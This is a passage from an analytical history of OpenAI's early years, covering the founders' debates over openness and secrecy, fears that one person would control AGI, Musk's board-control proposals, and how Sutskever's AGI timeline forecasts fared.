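The same reasoning can count against secrecy. A lab that stops publishing and reaches AGI first has a monopoly that its owner may abuse. If permanent dictatorship is about as bad as an accident with unsafe AI, the huge multiple applies to both and cancels out, so the choice depends on which disaster is more likely. Sutskever doesn't mention this danger in the email, although preventing concentrated power was one of the main reasons OpenAI existed. He and Brockman raised it with Musk twenty months later.

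Timing is another difficulty. Suppose a lab publishes everything until c years before it reaches AGI, and a rival stays level with it by reading the papers. After that, the rival works alone at a fraction r of the lab's speed. It needs c/r years to finish what the lab finishes in c, so the lab's lead is

c(1/r − 1) years

If the rival is half as fast, the lead is as long as the period of secrecy. If the rival is 80 percent as fast, the lead is only a quarter of that period, so a lab that wants a year for testing has to stop publishing four years before AGI. If the rival is equally fast, secrecy gives no lead, and a rival with the overwhelming hardware that Sutskever had in mind might be faster. The lab must also know when AGI is four years away, and Sutskever gave no test for what counted as "closer".

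Without such a test, OpenAI could decide for itself when secrecy was justified. Microsoft's later investment deal covered only technology that fell short of AGI. As TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* points out, OpenAI therefore had reason to describe its systems as close enough to AGI to keep secret, but not so close that it could no longer sell them to Microsoft.

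### Safety policy or recruiting tactic?

TheWrap concludes that OpenAI's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. OpenAI did have a recruiting problem. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus worth $125,000. One person it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another was getting about $765,000 in cash and stock at Google. OpenAI couldn't match that pay, but it could offer the chance to work in public for a nonprofit. Sutskever had left Google only weeks before, so he knew from experience what might persuade someone to take a pay cut.

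TheWrap quotes the remark about recruitment but leaves out the sentence about a hard takeoff. Recruitment is Sutskever's reason for being open in 2016, while the danger of a hard takeoff is his reason for becoming less open later.

There is good evidence that the safety reason was sincere. Sutskever gave it privately to colleagues who weren't asking him to justify secrecy. OpenAI had no investors or products yet, so withholding research wouldn't have earned it anything. The idea of holding work back also predated Alexander's essay, since Altman had told Musk in June 2015 that they would have an ongoing conversation about what to open-source.

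Sutskever makes no principled case for openness in his reply, such as that sharing research spreads power or lets outsiders check it. Musk and Altman had made the argument about power to Levy in December, so they may have believed it even if Sutskever was thinking mainly about hiring. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, and it is unclear which parts of the reply he had thought about.

The founders did tell the public part of the plan. In March 2016, Brockman showed Musk his answers to questions from a *Wired* fact checker. He wrote that OpenAI believed giving away its research was best in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in all cases. Musk replied, "Sounds good." In the article that *Wired* published in April, Brockman said that OpenAI would produce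 a lot of open-source code but would also have a lot of work it wasn't ready to release.

Brockman's public answer is weaker than Sutskever's private one in three ways. Brockman wrote only that becoming less open might make sense, while Sutskever wrote that it "will make sense". Brockman gave the example of a dangerous technology, but Sutskever was writing about the science in general. Brockman's phrase "not to immediately share" also suggests a delay, whereas Sutskever was content not to share at all. A careful reader of *Wired* could have learned that OpenAI might hold things back, but would not have known that its research director already expected it to.

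Google's policy staff also misread OpenAI. According to The Verge, Brockman told Musk in May 2016 that the staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that all closed-source AI was wrong. He planned to reassure them, and wrote that OpenAI had no problem with other people keeping things proprietary and "may even generate revenue" itself one day. Within six months of the launch, OpenAI's leaders were privately comfortable with closed AI at other companies and expected to have some of their own. They seem to have had a sincere safety reason for becoming less open later, but they also let recruits and the public expect openness to last longer than they planned.

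When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing how it had built the model, Sutskever told a reporter that "flat out, we were wrong" about sharing research. He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In 2016 he had defended openness only as a temporary policy, and safety was the only reason he gave for ending it. In 2023 he said that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret, although he thought that would change.

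### What "open" meant

The founders used the word in several senses, and the differences later became part of the lawsuit.

| Date | Where | What OpenAI would share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Altman's interview with Levy | Everything it develops |
| December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Open-source technology, "when applicable" |
| January 2016 | Sutskever's email | The benefits of AI, and the science only for now |
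| March 2016 | Brockman's answers for *Wired* | All the benefits, and research unless it becomes dangerous |
| October 2020 | Altman's texts to Musk | Access to its language model through an online service |

In a March 2024 post, OpenAI used Sutskever's definition against Musk, quoting the email as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation omits the sentence about a hard takeoff and stops just before the parenthesis about recruitment. It therefore gives Sutskever's definition of "open" without his reason for closing later or his reason for being open at first. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had signed off on not always sharing the science. That is fair, though a one-word reply sent within five minutes is weak evidence that he had agreed to any particular policy.

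At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of anyone promising Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman had said something very close to that in a joint interview with Musk, but telling a journalist this did not amount to promising it to Musk as a donor.

Musk testified that he came up with OpenAI's name, "which means open source". Savitt then confronted him with the "yup", according to *Law*, Lopatto and Robertson's live notes from the courtroom (2026). Savitt also asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026) reports that when Musk was asked about emails in which the founders discussed making the technology closed-source or earning money from it,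 he said that Altman and others had reassured him. In 2020, when Microsoft got an exclusive license to OpenAI's model GPT-3, Musk told Altman that OpenAI looked hypocritical and should "at least change the name".

### The case for openness

The lawsuit also revived the argument over openness. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, compared open-sourcing advanced AI to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, some of them by invoking "the fantasy of existential risk", according to Fortune (2024). LeCun's objection will persuade only people who share his view of the risk. The investor Marc Andreessen instead took up Khosla's comparison and raised concerns about OpenAI's safety protocols. His reply is more useful, because secrecy protects nobody if a lab can't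 stop thieves, and could even leave a country's most capable spies with the technology and everyone else without it.

A better defense starts from scrutiny. The more people who can examine a system, the more likely someone is to find a dangerous flaw, but the more likely it also is that someone will run the system without testing it. If each of N groups independently has a chance p of doing something, the chance that at least one does it is

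1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each group has a 2 percent chance of finding a given flaw and a 1 percent chance of being reckless enough to run the system untested.

| Groups with access | Someone finds the flaw | Someone runs it untested |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With 500 groups, both are almost certain, so the outcome depends on which happens first and whether anyone can repair the damage. In a soft takeoff, a reckless group's mistake may cause a limited accident that others learn from, but in a hard takeoff there may be no chance to use what the reviewers found.

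The case for openness is stronger than Sutskever's email suggests, as long as hardware stays scarce and the groups that have it pay attention to what reviewers find. If 500 groups can read the code but only five can afford to run it at full scale, someone will almost certainly find the flaw, and the chance that a reckless group runs the system is only 5 percent. Sutskever's warning is about groups with access to an overwhelming amount of hardware, which implies that few groups would be dangerous.

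Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the most systematic attempt to weigh these effects. Bostrom considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expects more openness to be mostly good in the short term. As labs get close to advanced AI, however, sharing code and science could make the race so tight that no lab could win while using a safety method that slows it down or limits what its AI can do. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in both periods.

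Bostrom's conclusion is similar to Sutskever's in that both favor open research now and more caution later, but Sutskever didn't say whether safety research should stay open. OpenAI's 2018 Charter did make an exception for safety research. Bostrom also points out that openness probably makes AI arrive sooner. This could be good for people alive today, who might otherwise die before they benefit from AI, but future generations would gain little from an earlier date and could lose a great deal if the transition goes badly.

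Bostrom is more favorable to openness than Alexander on the question of concentrated power. A small group could gain a monopoly by discovering a crucial algorithm and keeping it secret, or by controlling most of the world's computing power. He thinks the first is more likely, and publishing algorithms would prevent it. A similar fear was behind Altman's 2015 remark that AI might be one algorithm away, and openness is a direct remedy if AGI arrives that way.

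Openness does much less if the lab with the most hardware wins. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made this point in a January 2018 email to Musk, quoted by The Verge. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be making things worse. Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford, so OpenAI would be helping "for free" the company it was supposed to balance.

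## The fear that one person would control AGI, 2016 to 2018

Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, but ten weeks after the launch he already feared that OpenAI would lose. On February 22, 2016, he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman had asked what to pay new staff, and Musk told him to spend whatever it took. In emails that began the same month, Musk agreed to give OpenAI $20 million a year for three years.

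Musk gave no example of this philosophy. He may have been thinking of Hassabis's idea of a single careful project, but having a single project is very different from having a single ruler, and Hassabis answered to Google.

Musk seems to have tied the danger to one person, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge report on the trial, quotes Brockman's testimony that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. Brockman recalled that Musk's first question at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant and had reason to make Musk look obsessive, but Musk's own emails support this account. In one from 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI in the Puppy Bowl, a televised mock football game with puppies. That December he told colleagues at Neuralink,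 his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it left people with less sense of urgency.

The rivalry was also about staff. In a 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left Google for OpenAI. By that account, their friendship ended over recruitment rather than a disagreement about the fate of humanity.

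### "Slow Demis down"

On February 16, 2018, as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, Shivon Zilis texted him about Hassabis. Zilis worked for Musk and had been his go-between with OpenAI. (Digitpatrox describes her as an OpenAI board member at the time, but in March she was still advising Musk that she should not join yet.) She saw "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and she thought Musk underestimated his own ability to do that. Musk suggested they talk by phone and doubted that he could slow Hassabis down "in a meaningful way".

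Zilis didn't specify a method in her message, which PC Gamer compares to a mob boss's. She could have meant hiring away DeepMind's researchers or lobbying Google. The written exchange ends with a plan to talk.

Slowing the leader could also backfire. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. With full information and maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 on the model's scale gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and cutting the lead to 0.3 raises the chance to 70 percent. Zilis's idea therefore makes sense only if Hassabis winning is the main danger, or if the delay gives everyone time for safety research without narrowing his lead.

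In the same exchange, according to The Verge, Musk said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. He had decided to build his counterweight there. In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that Tesla had at least "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". On December 26, after reading a *New York Times* article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, he wrote the email lamenting whose hands humanity's future was in. The person's name is blacked out in OpenAI's copy of the email, but the trial exhibit shows it as "Demis".

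Nando de Freitas, who spent more than a decade at DeepMind and reported directly to Hassabis, read the emails when they became public in November 2024. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes his reply that most of their content about DeepMind is "absolute rubbish". He wrote that he and his colleagues were "simply scientists" and had opened their labs to visitors, "especially Elon", who abused their openness.

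De Freitas had left for Microsoft by then, so he wasn't defending his employer, and he knew Hassabis far better than Musk's circle did. His reply is good evidence that DeepMind's researchers weren't planning to rule the world. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if they had built AGI, because they didn't own their work. Though he rejected the accusation against Hassabis, de Freitas shared the worry about who would end up in control. He complained about "a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists" and said that the people must decide.

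### A company needs an owner

The cost of computing raised the same worry within OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk he had reason to believe that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. A nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much in donations. A company might raise it from investors, but someone would have to control the company.

On July 21 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that China would "do whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and set out a sequence, which OpenAI later published:

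1. An AI research nonprofit, through the end of 2017
2. A for-profit company for AI research and hardware, starting in 2018
3. A "government project (when: ??)"

The later fight was all about the second step, but the third implies that Brockman didn't expect any private company to keep AGI for good. A government could protect the work from spies far better than a start-up could, but it would also gain the unilateral advantage that the founders feared in private hands. In the part of his email that isn't redacted, Brockman didn't name a government or say what would trigger the handover.

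On August 11, OpenAI's program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and negotiations over the company began.

Zilis spoke with Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August and sent Musk their open questions just after midnight on August 28. She wrote that their one non-negotiable point was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. Musk could control the company for the first two or three years, but after that power had to be spread out, whatever happened to the other founders. They also wondered whether everyone else together could overrule him in an extreme case. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

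Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" for Musk if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but they wanted that control to have an end date. The date had to come before AGI, because someone with absolute control of AGI might be able to ignore the courts that would enforce an agreement to hand over power. In July, Sutskever had forecast that AGI was at least four years away, which left one or two years between the end date and AGI.

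### Four seats out of sixteen

Sutskever suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have given Musk half the votes. In an email to Sutskever on September 13, Musk asked for four seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve people, or to sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

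| Size of the board | Share held by Musk's four seats | Share held by Musk and his three co-founders |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

On a board of sixteen, Musk wrote, he would have 25 percent influence, the least he was comfortable with. He and his co-founders would together have seven of the sixteen votes. If everyone else they had invited to join was against them, he thought, "we should probably lose".

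If his four appointees voted with him, Musk could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. One new director would have been enough to end it, but he also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Two objections would therefore have blocked any change, so he could have kept the board at seven. Even on a board of sixteen, nobody could have removed his appointees without his consent.

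The same rule also protected Musk's co-founders, since any two of them could have blocked new directors who favored him. Musk wrote the email at 12:40 a.m., said he was "super tired", and was offering a sketch to discuss. He didn't expect the details to matter, because in his experience a single board vote was almost never pivotal. OpenAI's board did hold a pivotal vote in November 2023, when it fired Altman.

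### "Honest Thoughts"

A week later, on September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been about to commit to the deal when they realized they had been careless about "the implications of control for the world". They said they hadn't seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so had seemed too hubristic.

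Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they argued that the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control" was extremely important to him. For instance, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he said he hated the job. They feared he would decide to keep control as the company got closer to AGI, even if he did not intend to at the time.

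Their next argument didn't depend on Musk's character. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They concluded that it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when they could build one that prevented anyone from becoming a dictator.

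The second argument is better, because it would apply equally to someone they trusted completely. Its weakness is that it assumes they could find such a structure and still raise the money, and they didn't describe one. They used Musk's wish to be chief executive as their example and left out their best evidence against his plan, which was the rule that let him block new directors.

Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter much more than any individual. So far Musk has been closer to right. After the board fired Altman in 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. But a threat to quit works only while a company needs its staff. If AI can do the research itself, the owner can let the staff go, which is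 what Brockman and Sutskever were worried about.

In the same email, they also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment and didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered to him. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He didn't respond to the point about dictatorship. In the court's copy, transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Musk added within the hour that the earlier deal was off the table, and Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI's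 copy lists all three replies at 2:17 p.m., which makes it look as if Altman took a side much sooner than he did.

### What happens when the controller dies

At the trial, Altman described a conversation that doesn't appear in the email, in which Musk's co-founders asked him what would happen to his control when he died. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalled Musk answering something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

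If Musk did say this about his children, it goes well beyond wanting firm control of a start-up. Founders often leave shares to their families, but passing control of AGI from parent to child would create a dynasty. By Altman's account, Musk also said he hadn't thought about it much, so the remark may have been a careless answer to an unexpected question. The story helped Altman's defense, and OpenAI had already told a version of it that January in a post attacking Musk's case. The remark would have been a far better example for "Honest Thoughts" than the job title, though Brockman and Sutskever may have left it out because they still hoped to work with Musk.

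Jurors heard this testimony but did not have to decide whether the fear was reasonable. The Information reported that when one of Musk's lawyers argued that AI could kill everyone, Gonzalez Rogers replied that plenty of people probably wouldn't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either, "but it doesn't matter".

### What a dictatorship would require

Someone could become a dictator through AGI only if the AGI obeyed them and gave them power that no rival or government could match for long. The founders' emails about control mostly assume the AGI would obey. If nobody could control it, it would not matter who owned it.

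A hard takeoff makes such power more likely but isn't necessary for it. Suppose five labs start with equal computing power. Four of them double theirs every year, and the fifth triples its own because it earns more money to reinvest. The fifth lab starts with 20 percent of the total, passes half during the fourth year and has more than 93 percent after ten years. This can happen even if AI capability grows smoothly throughout.

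This kind of dominance is easier to prevent. The lab would have to triple its computing power every year for ten years, to about 59,000 times the original amount, and outspend everyone else the whole time. Governments would have years to tax the lab, regulate it or break it up, though they might still fail if they had come to depend on it.

By 2017 the founders were also thinking about this slower route, and planning to take it themselves. In his July email, Sutskever proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". If the plan had worked, OpenAI would have had the dangerous lead, so who controlled OpenAI would have mattered even more.

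Most documents from this period are about who would control AGI, and their mentions of speed are usually about how fast a lab is working or how soon AGI might arrive.

| Date | Document | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk on "one mind to rule the world" | DeepMind is making "major progress" | DeepMind must not win |
| July 12, 2017 | Sutskever on the business of AGI | Hardware will improve tenfold a year, and AGI may be only years away | OpenAI should have the best hardware |
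| July 21, 2017 | Brockman's sequence | Dates for the first two steps only | A government takes over in the end |
| August 2017 | Zilis's notes | Nothing on AI, but a limit of two to three years on Musk's control | No one person may have absolute control |
| September 13, 2017 | Musk's board plan | Nothing on AI | Musk has control at first |
| September 20, 2017 | "Honest Thoughts" | Nothing | Nobody should be able to become a dictator |
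| February 2018 | Zilis on Hassabis | Someone must slow him down | Implied |

None of these documents describes a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Sutskever had written about a hard takeoff in January 2016, so he knew the idea and may have taken it for granted twenty months later. But he and Brockman didn't appeal to it when they had the most reason to, and their argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive gradually can accept all of "Honest Thoughts", as long as they also think the leading company could stay ahead.

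Brockman thought everyone dying would be worse than a dictatorship. On January 31, 2018, he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. In the racing model, anyone who believes this has an enmity below 1, and so has less reason to give up safety to win.

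Brockman listed this under ways for OpenAI to keep the moral high ground, which he called its "biggest tool", so he was partly thinking about its reputation. But he also wrote that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. He was writing to Musk, who had just said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and wanted drastic action.

### A sincere fear or a bargaining tool?

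In his reply to "Honest Thoughts", Musk implied that the talk of dictatorship was cover for a start-up built with his money. Brockman and Sutskever did have money at stake. A table of shares that Musk's money manager described as their proposal gave Musk 51.2 percent and the other three founders about 11 percent each. They had therefore been ready to give a majority to the man they soon described as a possible dictator. They admitted in the email that they hadn't pressed him about control because they thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

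Musk's co-founders also had reasons to refuse him that were unrelated to the fear that he would control AGI. Altman told the jury that Musk's proposed split of the shares undervalued the work of Altman's co-founders, and that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. In Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Brockman recalls Musk telling researchers that "kids on the internet could do a better job" than an early language model. Musk's co-founders doubted that he had the patience to run the company. His temper probably also counted against him. According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after his co-founders refused him absolute control.

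The journal Brockman kept that autumn is the best evidence about motives, because he didn't expect a court to read it. According to OpenAI, Zilis had told him and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing the agreement not to recruit away staff. If the board still consisted of Altman, Musk and Clark, as it had in August, the two seats would have given Musk three of five votes, and so control of the nonprofit as well.

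On November 6 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk, and that "the true answer is that we want him out".

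Musk's lawyers quoted several of these lines to show that his co-founders were hiding their plans from him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms and never did, because he thought it would be dishonest to accept them and then change course. The longer text supports OpenAI on that point. The lawyers also cut one sentence short. They quote Brockman predicting that Musk will correctly say his co-founders weren't honest about "still wanting to do the for profit", but the sentence in the journal continues "just without him". The full sentence is awkward for both sides because it suggests that Musk already knew about the for-profit plan and that his partners wanted to carry it out behind his back.

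The journal also shows that Brockman thought about getting rich. Musk's lawyer confronted him with a 2017 entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). PC Gamer quotes another private note, whose writer says that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad", and attributes it to Altman. But the note is undated and its authorship is unclear, so it isn't good evidence against any one founder.

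None of this is illegal in itself. Brunson, an outside expert quoted by Fortune (2026), points out that a nonprofit may own a profitable company. Brunson finds it hard to see how anyone defrauded Musk unless his partners had explicitly promised him never to create such a company.

Wanting Musk out does not show that the fear was false, since people who were afraid of his having absolute control would want him out too. The order of events is more informative, because Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that one-person control was unacceptable more than three weeks before "Honest Thoughts", while they were still hoping for a deal. When they raised it with Musk directly, they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that was what it took to work with him. They also raised similar doubts about Altman, their most likely ally against Musk. Raising these concerns was a terrible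 negotiating tactic, because it lost them the deal. They probably meant what they wrote about dictatorship, though by their own account they had avoided thinking about it while the shares looked attractive.

Musk used his fear of DeepMind in 2016 to argue for higher pay, in 2017 to argue for a company that he would control, and in early 2018 to argue for merging OpenAI into Tesla, where he was already chief executive. He had put pressure on the others during the August 2017 negotiations by stopping a regular $5 million donation. He may well have believed that only Tesla could compete with Google. But while the need for a counterweight is a reason to have a second powerful company, it doesn't explain why one man should control it.

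## How fast OpenAI's founders and researchers expected AGI to arrive, 2016 to 2019

The fight over who would control AGI was urgent only if AGI was close. OpenAI's founders thought it might be, and they gave dates in several emails. A date for AGI doesn't settle how suddenly AI will improve. Someone could expect AGI in 2060 and vastly superhuman AI a week later, or AGI in 2025 followed by ten years of steady progress. A fast takeoff would leave people little time to react, however many years they had to prepare before AGI arrived.

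The date AGI arrives can also affect how suddenly it takes off. If only the right program is missing, then the longer researchers take to find it, the faster computers will be and the more spare computing power the program will have. A late AGI could therefore bring a harder takeoff than an early one. In their emails, the founders mostly discuss the date and usually don't say what it implies about how sudden the takeoff would be.

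### Musk's odds on DeepMind

On February 19, 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year. In the email, which OpenAI published in 2024, he said the probability might not pass 50 percent in two to three years but would probably pass 10 percent. He didn't define a deep mind but presumably meant something like AGI. By comparison, the log-normal forecast that Legg published in 2011 implies only about a 1 percent chance that any lab would create human-level AI by February 2019.

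Musk added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which means he was leaning towards high numbers on purpose. His 10 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how seriously he took DeepMind than of when he expected AGI.

He was also surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out how a machine could form concepts, which didn't sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever replied the same morning that solving concepts would not be enough. AI would also need to learn from unlabeled data, apply what it learned in one task to another, and keep learning throughout its life. He added that AI was still doing "pretty badly with language". Sutskever thought the main obstacle was a lack of key ideas. He said computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell", and that big clusters mattered less than top people.

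Altman had written a year earlier that AI might be one algorithm away. Sutskever's list implies a longer wait, but AI could still improve suddenly. Progress will look gradual if each missing idea makes AI somewhat better, but if none of them is much use without the others, AI will barely improve until someone finds the last one.

### Sutskever's forecast of July 2017

Sixteen months later, Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power mattered. On June 12, 2017, he told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In the past, he said, a large cluster had only let a lab run more experiments at once, so a university could still compete with Google. Now hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) could work together on one experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle.

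On July 12 Sutskever turned this into a forecast. He argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. In his view, researchers couldn't keep all of a longer experiment in their heads, and if an experiment took less time, they used a bigger model. The speed of their computers therefore limited what they could discover. He saw good reason to believe that hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in all. After four years, a ten-day experiment could do as much computing as 2017 hardware would do in about 270 years.

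He wrote that in "as little as four years", an overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years by experimenting with AIs that compete against one another in simulations. He gave no probabilities, but on his fastest timeline the hardware would be ready in July 2021 and AGI would arrive between July 2023 and July 2025.

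Sutskever didn't explain why 10,000 times the hardware of 2017 would be enough, but a rough calculation shows that the number wasn't absurd. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, each capable of about 10^13 operations a second. A cluster 10,000 times faster would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in a twelve-hour night, nearly nine times what Altman's 2015 figures imply for 20 years of brain activity. If each signal between neurons took a thousand operations instead of one, the same run would cover about two months of brain activity.

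The email also has implications for how suddenly AGI would arrive. Sutskever expected the hardware to be ready two to four years before the algorithm. If hardware kept improving for the fifth year he mentioned, a run that took a whole night in 2021 would take little more than an hour by the time someone found the algorithm. The lab could then immediately train a much larger model. But researchers would have spent those years experimenting on nearly the same hardware, so they would probably have seen partial successes first.

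He had a reason to be optimistic, because he was asking for money. In the same email, he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Brockman was also asking for funds when he made his forecast in January 2018. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might really happen within ten years, by January 2028. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years, but nobody had done so by January 2021.

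The hardware forecast was much too high. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2022 was about eight times as fast as its leading one in 2017, not 100,000 times. Labs made up part of the difference by using more chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a growth rate of four to five times a year for the total computing power used to train leading models.

| Growth per year | After four years | After five years | Time to grow 10,000 times |
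|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Sutskever) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 4 years |
| 5 times | 625 | 3,125 | 5.7 years |
| 4 times | 256 | 1,024 | 6.6 years |

At these slower rates, the growth that Sutskever hoped for by July 2021 took until 2023 or early 2024. Adding his two to four years for finding the algorithm moves his estimate for AGI to between spring 2025 and spring 2028. This corrects only the growth rate, and the result still depends on his guesses about how much hardware is enough and how long the search will take.

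His estimate of less than $10 billion for the hardware looks low too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 alone, though that was the cost of renting computers, not buying them.

### How the three-year predictions turned out

In the July email, Sutskever also made four predictions for the next three years, which are easier to check than a forecast of AGI.

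| Prediction for July 2020 | Where things stood by then | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | In October 2019 OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube, but it managed the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time | Not by late 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No neural network had done so, though a conventional theorem-proving program settled the 63-year-old Robbins conjecture in 1996 | By 2026 |
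| AIs consistently win programming competitions | No AI was close. DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the level of the median contestant in 2022 | In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11 |
| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | Google announced Meena in January 2020. It scored 79 percent on Google's measure of sensible and specific replies, and people scored 86 percent | About on time |

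He was also right about the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute tests.

One prediction came true on time, two were five or six years late, and one still hasn't come true. Some of his shorter-term forecasts did worse. He promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, small changes to an input that fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017, and researchers still haven't solved them. In June 2017 he expected a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube or do one of two similar tricks within six months. In December 2018 Altman told Musk to expect the cube early the next year, but the hand didn't solve it until October 2019.

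Language came first, even though Sutskever had called it a weakness in 2016, and robotics came last despite OpenAI's heavy investment in it. If one discovery had unlocked intelligence in general, convincing chatbots, programs that win coding contests and capable robots should have appeared at about the same time, but they were spread over more than six years. This is some evidence against a sudden jump to human level, but it doesn't settle how fast AI will improve after reaching it.

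### From a missing algorithm to more computing power

Karpathy went further than Sutskever in his email to Musk of January 31, 2018, where he strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. He wrote that new algorithms alone were "inert without the scale to also make them scary".

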